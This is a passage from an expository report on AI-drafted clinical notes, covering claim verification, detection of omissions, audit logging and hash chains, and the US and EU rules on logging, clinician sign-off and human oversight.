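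Citations from a model's memory are much less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues instructed three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim. The best model cited 577 papers, of which 15.3% were relevant and 78.9% were real papers from unrelated fields, so a clinician who checked only that a paper existed would usually find one. AI judges accepted fabricated citations because they had no outside data to check them against. Links within a patient's record should be more reliable, since software can restrict the model to citing documents it has received.

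### Claim-locked reporting

In August 2026, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, published a strict version of the values-first approach, called claim-locked reporting. They designed it for reports on statistical results and have not tested it on visit notes. It works in four steps:

1. Software turns the finished results into a ledger of claims. Each entry contains the claim's numbers, its direction (such as an increase or a decrease), pointers to its evidence, and a limit on how strongly the report may word it.
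2. An automatic audit compares each claim with a fixed list of risks. A claim that raises a concern gets weaker wording or drops out of the report.
3. Ordinary code prints the numbers and directions from the ledger.
4. A language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

In one of their examples, a brain-scan study compared people with and without obesity. It found that 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between the groups, but only 8 did after adjusting for body mass index, the measure that defined the groups. A model writing freely could report the 10,041 as an effect of obesity, and the number and link would both be correct. The ledger stores both numbers as one claim and bans the phrase "independent obesity effect".

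The team generated reports repeatedly from the same results and measured how much the numbers in them overlapped. The overlap was 98.5% for claim-locked reports, 61.1% when the model chose the numbers and code put them in a template, and 32.3% for free writing. The claim-locked score is high partly because code prints the same ledger every time. High overlap also does not show that the numbers are correct, because a report can repeat the same error every time.

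A test on clinical trial results came closer to measuring accuracy. Human reviewers read 120 reports per method to check whether each kept the direction of the trial's result. None of the claim-locked reports reversed it, although four were unclear. The other six methods reversed it in 5.6% to 14.3% of the reports that gave a clear direction. But the ledger received the correct direction as an input, so the test shows that the method preserves a known result and leaves open whether it can extract one from a document.

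In the example report, the creatinine would be easy to lock because it is structured data. The dose may exist only in speech, and if the extraction step took 2.5 mg from the retracted suggestion, the ledger would lock in the mistake. For the allergies, the ledger could store "not asked" and allow only the wording "allergies not discussed". That would prevent the false statement, as long as the software had correctly determined that nobody asked.

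### How automatic checks work

The simplest check compares numbers and units. Software finds a value in the report, opens its source, converts the unit if necessary and allows for rounding. A laboratory result of 159 µmol/L matches a reported creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL but not 18 mg/dL. The five-month-old result would also pass, because its number is correct.

Consistency rules compare values with each other. For example, a rule could flag apixaban 2.5 mg unless the patient meets two of the three conditions for that dose, based on a recent weight and a creatinine from, say, the past month. That rule would catch the old result. It would also flag a patient with no recorded weight if the other two conditions did not determine whether the patient qualified.

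These rules depend on recognising what each value is. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, tested this on tables from ten simulated cancer trials, with 15 planted errors in each. Programmed rules did all the arithmetic, and they found every error when the table labels used the expected wording. After the team reworded the labels, the rules found 47% of the errors on their own and 99% when a language model interpreted the labels. Seven statisticians, each given one trial's tables and up to about an hour, also found 47%. The comparison favours the software, since its rules covered every type of error planted. Still, using a language model to interpret labels and programmed rules to do the arithmetic would suit clinical notes, where "creatinine", "Cr" and "kidney function" may all label the same number.

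For statements in prose, a language model can judge whether the source supports the sentence. DiaSentinel, a hospital system that estimates patients' risk of type 2 diabetes and drafts a report, combines this with programmed checks. As Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DIASENTINEL*, four programmed checks compare the draft with data from earlier steps:

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
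| Risk | The risk score and category in the report with the system's prediction |
| Numbers | Values in the report with the patient's record |
| Trends | Statements such as "rising" with a trend calculated from past results |
| Citations | The guideline source and page with the passages the system retrieved |

A model then judges whether the guideline passages support the recommendations. DiaSentinel leaves the draft unchanged and shows the clinician each discrepancy to accept or override. It also displays the original records below the report without passing them through a language model.

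The programmed checks caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. With so few errors, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. The model caught 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations. In three of the four misses, it returned "uncertain", which the software treated as a pass. Treating "uncertain" as a warning would have caught those three but might also have raised more false alarms. All the cases were synthetic, so the results are only limited evidence of performance on real reports.

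*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks a whole hospital summary against the patient's record. It splits the summary into single claims and the record into single facts. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant facts, with their dates and the type of clinician who wrote them. A model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, and gives a reason. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, it was for a procedure.

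*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final test set, which has 13,070 statements from human-written and AI-written summaries for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. Fox and colleagues report that the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

Agreeing with the majority verdict does not make the software better than a clinician, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's and so easier to agree with. The 2025 paper concluded that the software was better by comparing an earlier result of 92.7% with the highest agreement between individual clinicians, 88.5%. When at least one clinician marked a statement as unsupported, agreement between the clinicians fell to between 31% and 34%, which is about what a two-to-one split produces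 if agreement is counted by pairs. A high overall score is therefore little evidence of how well the software handles doubtful statements.

VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it would accept an unsupported diagnosis from an earlier note. It could not confirm something the patient said for the first time today unless it had the transcript.

### Why AI judges miss omissions

All these checks start from something in the report. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the three-scribe census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could also detect missing facts. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 of the pairs they evaluated, one note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202, one note had an added or altered fact. Eight versions of a judge scored both notes in each pair without being told which one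 had the error.

The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when facts were added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts were omitted. These figures count ties as half, so chance is 50%. The team also tested Composo's own commercial judge, which scored 52% on omissions.

The likely reason is that a missing allergy, unlike an invented one, leaves no text for the judge to check. Telling a judge to look for missing information doesn't solve this. Two of the judges, given that instruction and asked to answer yes or no, flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the intact ones. Rewording the instructions, taking eight votes and using software to improve the prompt did not produce a usable detector either.

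Splitting the open question into many small ones helped. In the team's pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 of them, without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The pipeline then checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if a critical one is missing. For the example visit, "takes ibuprofen most days" would be on the list, and the check would find it absent from the note. The alternative is a single prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check them in one go, with enough room to reason.

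| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Intact test notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Other scribe notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The scribe notes came from the commercial products in the census. Both new methods flagged far more of them, including many that had passed the census. Some of those flags were probably justified, given the census's strict standard. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of those with a known omission and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would need to reset the threshold for its own notes before relying on either method.

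The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note but returns only a score. The pipeline costs about 45 cents and identifies the missing fact, which is much more useful to a clinician with little time. However, the pipeline is worse than the ordinary judges at spotting invented content, so it needs another check alongside it.

Both methods nearly always fail when a fact missing from one part of the note appears elsewhere in it. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. If the draft left ibuprofen off the medication list but included "stop ibuprofen" in the plan, both methods would probably miss the omission. They also can't detect that a question was never asked, because the transcript then contains no fact to put on the list. For the allergy line, a simple rule that requires a question and an answer would work better.

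### Whether links help readers find errors

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their links on 20 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council. Participants answered questions about medical notes, each shown beside an AI summary. For half the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained an error relevant to the question, links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%. When experts had already verified the summary, the share rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also answered faster with links.

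This is encouraging, because the errors were real ones made by GPT-4 and a link often led straight to the text that contradicted the summary. But the readers were not clinicians, the notes were only about 300 words long, and the questions directed readers to the errors, which is help that a clinician signing a draft does not have.

There is little evidence from clinicians. Three neurologists rated the answers from Ahmed and colleagues' system as easier to verify than the alternatives, but their ratings don't show that they would catch more errors. Time may be the bigger obstacle, since medical experts preparing verified material for the reader study needed 10 to 25 minutes to check one summary of about 150 words and its links. Clinicians cannot do that for every visit, so a product should make the links for doses, allergies and test results the easiest to open. It should also log which links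 clinicians open, because a link can't help them find errors unless they open it.

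## Audit logs: recording what the system and its users did

A record of which links a clinician opened belongs in the audit log, which describes events, not in the provenance record, which describes where content came from. If a colleague opens the example report and closes it, the log gains an entry but the provenance stays the same, because the text hasn't changed. If a clinician discards a draft, no report is left for a provenance record to describe, but the log still shows that the scribe produced the draft.

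Investigating an error usually takes both provenance and audit logs. Provenance might show that the apixaban dose of 2.5 mg came from a transcript passage that ended too early. The log might show that the clinician signed the note without opening that passage, and that the note reached a pharmacy 11 minutes later.

### What ordinary access logs leave out

Hospitals already log activity in their record systems, largely to catch staff looking at records they have no reason to open. The US certification rules in force in August 2026 appear in eCFR's *Standards for health information technology to protect electronic health information*, part of the government's online code of regulations. They required a certified system's log to follow a standard called ASTM E2147-18, which covers actions, users and times. For the example visit, such a log might contain four lines:

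| Time | User | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Clinician | Opened chart |
| 14:20 | Scribe service account | Created note |
| 14:31 | Clinician | Edited note |
| 14:32 | Clinician | Signed note |

This log doesn't show which model wrote the note or which sentences it wrote. It also doesn't record what the edit at 14:31 changed, which could have been a comma or the dose. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the record system receives finished text and logs its arrival as a single event. If the clinician pastes in the draft from the scribe's window, the log may attribute the whole note to the clinician. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A global log for medical AI* that record-system audit logs do not capture the use of AI models.

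The scribe vendor's log could fill the gap if somebody can match it to the hospital's. The *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017) from HHS, the US health department, uses "audit trail" for a record that draws on the logs of applications, users and systems. Combining logs requires a shared identifier for each draft and clocks that agree. The certification rules require record systems to synchronise their clocks, but those rules don't cover an uncertified scribe. If the scribe's clock ran two minutes fast, a draft it revised at 14:31 would appear to have arrived after the clinician signed.

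### What an investigator has to reconstruct

Suppose the patient has a stroke three months after the visit, and the hospital wants to know how 2.5 mg got into the note. The logs, together with the artefacts they point to, would need to supply the following:

| Evidence | What to keep | A question it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input as it stood | Audio or transcript, and chart values as the software read them | Was the creatinine 1.8 or 0.8 when the scribe read it? |
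| Model and prompt | Version of each, with settings and template | Which other notes came from the same set-up? |
| Retrieved material | Documents and results that the software pulled in | Did an old medication list supply the 2.5? |
| Draft | The text before anyone edited it | Did the error start with the scribe or the clinician? |
| Edits | Each change, with its author and time | Did somebody change 5 to 2.5? |
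| Display | Text and warnings shown, and links opened | Could the clinician see a dose warning? |
| Signature | Signer, time and exact version signed | Did the text change after signing? |
| Transmission | Recipient, time and version sent | Who needs the correction? |

The input is hard to preserve because the chart keeps changing. A log can copy each value or store a pointer to it. Pointers save space, but they work only if the database keeps old values, such as the original creatinine result after the laboratory corrects it.

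*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisory layer for AI that coordinates care, such as referrals to nursing facilities. The layer freezes a time-stamped snapshot of the patient's data before the AI proposes an action, and records a hash of the snapshot in the log. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. The hospital can use the hash to confirm that a stored snapshot is the original, but it must also keep the snapshot, because nobody can recreate it from the hash.

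The record of what was displayed is the easiest item on the list to misread. Software can record that the draft was on screen for 12 seconds and that the allergy line was below the visible part of the page, but not whether the clinician read the dose.

### Why rerunning the model is not enough

Reconstructing an output means retrieving what the system stored when it produced the output, whereas rerunning means giving the model the same input again. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a log that investigators could "replay", by which they mean reading back the stored record. Each entry would contain the time, user, session, question, a hash of the patient data, the documents retrieved, the reasoning steps and an identifier for the output. They have not built the system. Since the log would keep only a hash of the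 patient data, an investigator would have to find the actual values elsewhere.

Rerunning a language model does not reliably reproduce its original output, partly because the model chooses words with some randomness. Noori and colleagues studied a system at the University of California San Diego that reads patients' notes to answer questions for a report on sepsis care. The system asked the same model each question seven times, using the same section of the notes. On average, two answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was lower on questions that required interpretation, such as whether a note described an infection (86.4%). When the question was whether the patient had already left hospital, the seven answers were not all the same for 36.6% of patients.

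Those were short answers from a fixed set of options, and a visit note gives the model far more chances to diverge. If each of the 29 sentences in an average note independently had a 95.4% chance of keeping its meaning in a rerun, the whole note would keep its meaning only about a quarter of the time. Reducing the model's randomness helps, but small rounding differences between runs can still change the next word.

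By the time of the stroke, the vendor may also have replaced the model or rewritten the prompt, and new results will have entered the chart, so a rerun that produced 5 mg would not show that the original draft did. Reruns are more useful for estimating how often an error occurs. If the hospital still had the original input, model and prompt, it could generate 50 drafts and count how many included the retracted dose, which would help it decide whether to check other notes.

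### MedLog

Computer networks have long used a common protocol called syslog to send records of events to a central log. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog as an equivalent for medical AI. It creates one record each time something calls a model, with nine fields. For the example report, they could contain:

| Field | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, time of the call, time the scribe fetched its inputs, MedLog version |
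| Model instance | Model and version, with a link to its model card |
| User identity | The scribe software that made the call and the clinician who started it |
| Target identity | The patient |
| Inputs | Prompt, transcript, creatinine result |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved documents, reasoning traces, confidence scores |
| Outputs | The unedited draft |
| Outcomes | The apixaban prescription, the later stroke |
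| User feedback | The clinician's rating or comment |

The software sends the record to a collector as a series of messages over a write-only connection. The first message, sent when the call begins, creates the event identifier and contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages include that identifier and add the artifacts, output, outcomes and feedback as they become available. A call that crashes halfway therefore still leaves a record, and the hospital can add an outcome, such as a stroke, three months later. Another identifier can link several calls in one task, such as transcription followed by drafting.

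MedLog has no separate field for a clinician's edits or signature. Its outcomes field can include traces from the record system's audit log, so a hospital could record edits and signatures there, but it would have to choose a format. MedLog also lets hospitals keep detailed traces for only a sample of calls. Sampling is fine for measuring average performance but poor for investigating a single error, because nobody knows on the day of the visit which note will need investigating. Hospitals should keep the inputs, versions and draft for every report that enters the record, and sample only the internal artifacts.

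The team tried MedLog in four places:

| Site | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracted answers for sepsis reporting | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

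The pilots show that hospitals can log AI at very different scales. But none of these systems drafted clinical reports, so the pilots don't show that MedLog would capture everything about an AI-drafted note. The number of records also depends on what triggers one. In Bern, the system logged a new prediction for each patient every five minutes. The system in Ho Chi Minh City created a record only when the model put the probability of severe tetanus above 50%. That log can reveal false alarms, but on its own it can't show which deteriorating patients the model missed.

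### What the Bern logs revealed about old results

The Bern model, BEACON, uses bedside and laboratory data to predict circulatory and respiratory failure. One of its inputs is lactate, a blood measure that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. For patients who went on to have circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

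The model had apparently learned that clinicians test more often when they are worried, and it treated the lack of a recent test as evidence of lower risk. A clinician could have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery. The patients in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but all of them were about to deteriorate, so a risk of 0.01 was far too low.

The developers had anticipated this problem but saw only a minor effect in earlier tests. Those tests left out moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when old data do the most harm. The team found the problem by using the logs to compare each prediction with the age of the data behind it.

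Although BEACON is not a scribe, a scribe's log could support the same kind of search if it recorded the age of each imported result. A clinic could then find every note that showed a creatinine result more than a month old beside an apixaban dose, without reopening each note.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Whoever controls a log may have a reason to alter it. A hash chain makes alterations visible by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

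h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the new entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, || joins two values end to end, and H is the hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version of this chain. This version uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and starts from a fixed value, since the first entry has no predecessor. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the position of the first mismatch.

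To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy hash function. It puts the previous hash and the new entry side by side to form one number, divides that number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is 10.

| Entry | Event | r | Number to divide | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scribe drafts apixaban 2.5 mg | 25 | 1025 | 55 |
| 2 | Draft stays on screen for 12 seconds | 12 | 5512 | 80 |
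| 3 | Clinician signs at 14:32 | 1432 | 801432 | 18 |

After the stroke, somebody changes the 12 seconds in entry 2 to 72 to make the review look more careful. The checking program divides 5572 by 97 and gets a remainder of 43, but the stored hash is 80, so it reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the forger also replaces the 80 with 43, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 431432 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 73, while the stored hash is 18.

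The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find another entry that produces the same hash. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate the hashes. In the example, that means storing 43 and 73, after which the altered chain passes every check. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted work, acknowledges that a chain alone does not prevent this. The remedy is to store a copy of the latest hash where the forger can't reach it. If the clinic had sent the original final hash, 18, to an outside party that evening, the mismatch with 73 would reveal the change. The outside copy would also reveal a simpler forgery, deleting entry 3, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Entries made since the last copy was sent can still be changed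 or deleted without detection, so a clinic should send a copy at least daily.

ClinGuard relies on this kind of external witness, storage that does not allow overwriting, and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. Alu and Oluwadare would instead store the log on a distributed ledger shared by approved institutions. Wu and colleagues argue that within a single hospital this adds overhead without strengthening the guarantee. They seem right, since one outside party holding the latest hash is enough to reveal that the log was rewritten.

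The chain takes very little computing time. On one workstation, ClinGuard took less than 0.04 milliseconds to add an entry and about two-thirds of a second to check a chain of 100,000 entries. Its developers tested this proof of concept on past records and synthetic patients, so a busy hospital may see different times. Deletion is a bigger problem because erasing an entry breaks the chain, which creates a conflict with the GDPR.

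### Missing events and false entries

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the latest hash was recorded, but it doesn't show that the entries are complete. If the scribe drafts a note and never logs it, the checking program can't detect the omission. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly leaves completeness out of its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that the software running AI agents kept about itself. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small and did not involve scribes, but the hash chain's failure follows from how such chains work and would hold for any number of omissions.

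Clinics can apply the same idea by comparing logs from systems that different organisations control. If the record system received 212 notes from the scribe in a week and the vendor's log contains only 209 drafts, someone should look for the three missing drafts. Comparing logs won't catch a clinician who uses a consumer chatbot on a personal phone and types the result into the record, because neither system logs the use of the chatbot.

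A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If a product writes "clinician reviewed note" whenever somebody presses the sign button, the chain will preserve that entry even if nobody reviewed it. The log should record the actions the software detected, such as "pressed sign after 12 seconds; opened no source links", so that a person can judge whether the clinician reviewed the note.

### HIPAA's duty to log and to look

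HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic patient data, sets two duties for both clinics and scribe vendors (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). The audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires them to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use this data. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) requires them to regularly review the resulting records, including audit logs and access reports.

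The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. If everyone on a shift shares one scribe account, the log can't show who edited a dose.

HIPAA doesn't specify which fields a log must contain or how often "regularly" means, and organisations may take account of their size, costs and risks when deciding. An AI scribe's log that records who used the product, when, and for which patient could well satisfy the audit-controls rule without the prompt, the model version or the unedited draft. The rule is meant to protect patient data from misuse, so a clinic that wants to investigate clinical errors has to ask for those records in its contract with the vendor.

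### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises Article 12 as requiring these systems to support automatic logging of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let both the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it after sale. Unlike HIPAA's rule, Article 12 is aimed at how the AI behaves. But it doesn't list required fields for medical systems either, so a provider could comply without storing every draft.

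A report-drafting tool can count as high-risk under either Article 6(1) or Article 6(2) of the Act. Article 6(1) applies if the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device requires assessment by an outside body, according to guidance from the EU's coordinating group of medical-device regulators (MDCG, 2025). Devices in Class IIa or above generally require outside assessment, while ordinary Class I devices and those that a hospital makes for its own use do not. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage.

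The first question for a scribe is therefore whether it is a medical device, which depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do:

| Tool | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Scribe that only writes down what people said | Probably not a device, so not high-risk |
| Scribe that also recommends an apixaban dose from age and creatinine | Probably a device in Class IIa or above, so high-risk |
| Imaging software that proposes findings for a report | Same |
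| Tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk under Annex III, and possibly as a device too |
| Tool that transcribes emergency calls | Outside the Annex III triage category |

The last two rows follow the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, as reported by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. The draft was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, so the final text may differ. The hardest case to classify is a scribe that summarises and selects, because leaving out a symptom influences the next clinician's decision even if the scribe's maker describes it as a typing aid.

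Selling the dose recommendation separately would not avoid the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that an add-on or remote service can be high-risk if it meets the conditions of Article 6(1). A vendor could therefore turn an exempt scribe into a regulated one with a software update, so clinics should ask about new features as well as the original product.

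None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Systems already on the market also have a grace period. Most scribes that count as high-risk would do so as medical devices, so the 2028 date would apply to them.

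The technical standards that would give providers a detailed way to comply are also late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard, on quality management. Clinics buying a scribe now can't rely on the Act to specify the scribe's log.

### The case against detailed logs

Many clinicians will reasonably object that logging every edit and every second on screen monitors them at work. Noori and colleagues acknowledge concerns about professional autonomy and recommend strong clinician representation on the bodies that govern these logs. They also warn that people may start working to whatever the log measures. If a hospital set a minimum of 60 seconds per note, clinicians could leave drafts open while they did something else, and recorded review times would rise without any better checking.

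Behaviour in a log is also easy to misinterpret. In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, study clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus. The team suggests that the reason could be alert fatigue, uncertainty about what the alerts meant, or the patients' already obvious deterioration, but on a performance dashboard, ignoring the alerts would look like negligence. Similarly, a clinician who signs a report after 12 seconds may have skipped the review or already corrected the draft line by line during the visit.

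The second worry is litigation. Lawyers in American malpractice cases already request audit logs from record systems, and a scribe log would give them much more information. An entry showing that the clinician never opened the source passage for the dose could be damaging in court, so hospitals and vendors have an incentive to record less.

Yet recording less does not remove the clinician's exposure, because the signed note still contains the wrong dose and the clinician's name. If a clinician corrected 2.5 mg to 5 mg and a software fault then restored the old figure, the clinician could not prove the correction without the draft and edits. A vendor has more to gain from a log that records less, because the draft and prompt may be the only evidence that its product caused the error.

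The surveillance objection is stronger, but it mainly concerns who can see the logs and what they can use them for. A hospital could keep the drafts, edits and signatures for every note, open named clinicians' records only to investigate a specific error or complaint, and use group figures for everything else. It has little reason to collect keystroke timings or continuous screen recordings, which add a lot of surveillance and would rarely help explain where a dose in a note came from.

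## Clinician sign-off: what turns a draft into a record

Sign-off is the act by which a named clinician accepts a draft as an entry in the record. It often takes one click, which an audit log might show as "14:32, clinician, signed note". That click can merge five different acts:

| Act | What the clinician does | With the example report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Brings the draft up on screen | Sees the note at 14:31 |
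| Reviewing | Reads the draft and checks it against something else | Compares 2.5 mg with the medication list |
| Correcting | Changes what is wrong | Replaces 2.5 mg with 5 mg |
| Authenticating | Proves who is signing | Enters a password or taps a badge |
| Attesting | States that the content is true | Accepts the words "accurate and complete" |

Authenticating is the easiest of these for software to confirm, because it only has to check that a password matches. But it only identifies the signer. If the clinician signs the example report without reading it, the authentication is valid but the clinician has no basis for the attestation, even if every line is true.

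### The London diabetes case

In 2025 a false diagnosis got into a London patient's record although, by the NHS's account, somebody had noticed the error. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his notes with him.

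The diagnosis came from a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to GP practices for processing incoming documents. The patient had been to hospital with tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary didn't mention it. It recorded chest pain, breathlessness, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

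Matthew Noble, a doctor representing the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser, who condenses incoming documents for the practice, had spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Nolan's outlet, Fortune, reviewed the records, so there is good evidence that they contained the false entries. The explanation of how the entries got there comes only from Noble, and Anima did not respond to questions. Nolan also only presumes that the summary triggered the invitation, though it is hard to think of another explanation.

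If Noble is right, the reviewer corrected the draft but the unedited version was filed. More careful reading would not have helped, but a warning such as "you are about to file the unedited draft and discard your changes" might have. It also matters who reviews the document. Noble said that every document requires review by "a human", whereas Nolan reports that tools in Annie's device class need a clinician to review their output. A medical summariser need not be a clinician, so a practice could meet Noble's standard without meeting the one Nolan reports.

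### What a signature means in American law

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet federal conditions. One of these, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, requires record entries to be "legible, complete, dated, timed, and authenticated" by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. A scribe can't fill that role, so a clinician must authenticate the entries.

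The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the rule to hospital inspectors in its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). Authors must take a specific action to verify that an entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. So "authenticated" in this rule covers attesting to the entry as well as proving identity.

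The guidelines also bar practitioners from authenticating an entry they cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet. Hospitals can't treat silence as approval, so a setting that finalises every AI draft after 48 hours unless someone objects would break the guidelines. The signature needs its own date and time, nobody may lend a signing code to a colleague, and the hospital has to show how it prevents changes to signed entries. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised much of the same manual in March 2026 but did not list the passage on authentication among its changes.

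The guidelines don't specify how an author should verify accuracy. The text of the federal rule for home health agencies, also in the eCFR, goes slightly further by requiring an author "who has reviewed and approved the entry", but it doesn't specify what to review the entry against either. The hospital rule doesn't cover independent clinics, which have to look to state law, insurers' terms and their own policies. One such policy, UTHealth Houston's university compliance page *Ambient Documentation*, treats any signed note as the provider's attestation that it is accurate and complete.

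The Food and Drug Administration has a more exact rule on electronic signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, but it covers records that the agency's regulations require, such as those from drug trials and manufacturing, and not ordinary visit notes. If the patient in the example visit had joined a trial whose database recorded the creatinine and the dose, Part 11 would govern signatures in that database. A signed record there must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The signature must also stay linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another one. Clinics would do well to copy the "meaning" field for visit notes, because it shows whether the signer wrote the note or checked it.

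### When human involvement counts in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties, like the logging duty in Article 12, cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

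Article 14 mainly sets requirements for the product. It does not require a signature, or even a check of every report. Imaging software that proposed a finding but gave the radiologist no way to inspect or reject it would have trouble complying, even if a radiologist signed every report.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, which are narrower for health data. Human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful rather than token. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

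A visit note is usually not a decision in this sense. If the clinician chose 5 mg during the visit and the scribe wrote 2.5 mg, signing the note carelessly is bad practice, but Article 22 is largely irrelevant. The article would matter if software calculated the dose and sent the prescription while the clinician approved each one by reflex. It can also apply when a human makes the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, an AI triage score that nurses almost never override could be one too.

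### The drafting fiction

Official guidance on AI scribes mostly relies on the clinician's review. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, October 2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments, medical colleges and health systems. Thirteen deal directly with scribes or AI-drafted records, and the other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and public-sector AI.

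"Drafting fiction" is Atiku's own term for a pattern across these documents, which treat AI-generated text as provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. Atiku means "fiction" as in "legal fiction", not as an accusation of deceit. Because the output is officially not yet a record, the convention assigns responsibility without anyone having to decide whether the output is reliable.

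The same convention serves different purposes in different documents. A leaflet from North East London reassures patients that the scribe "does not add anything directly" to their record. Manitoba's health system tells clinics to label notes as generated by the named scribe. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health makes the clinician confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

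Hardly any scribe guidance specifies how long a proper review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. At two minutes a note, a clinician with 20 visits a day needs 40 minutes for review, and someone has to add that time to the appointment schedule.

The guidance also tends not to say whether to check the draft against memory, the transcript, the recording, structured data or the patient's confirmation. For the example report, that choice determines which errors a reviewer could find. A clinician's memory might be enough to catch the retracted dose, and the laboratory system would show that the creatinine result was out of date. Checking the allergy line would still require the transcript or the recording.

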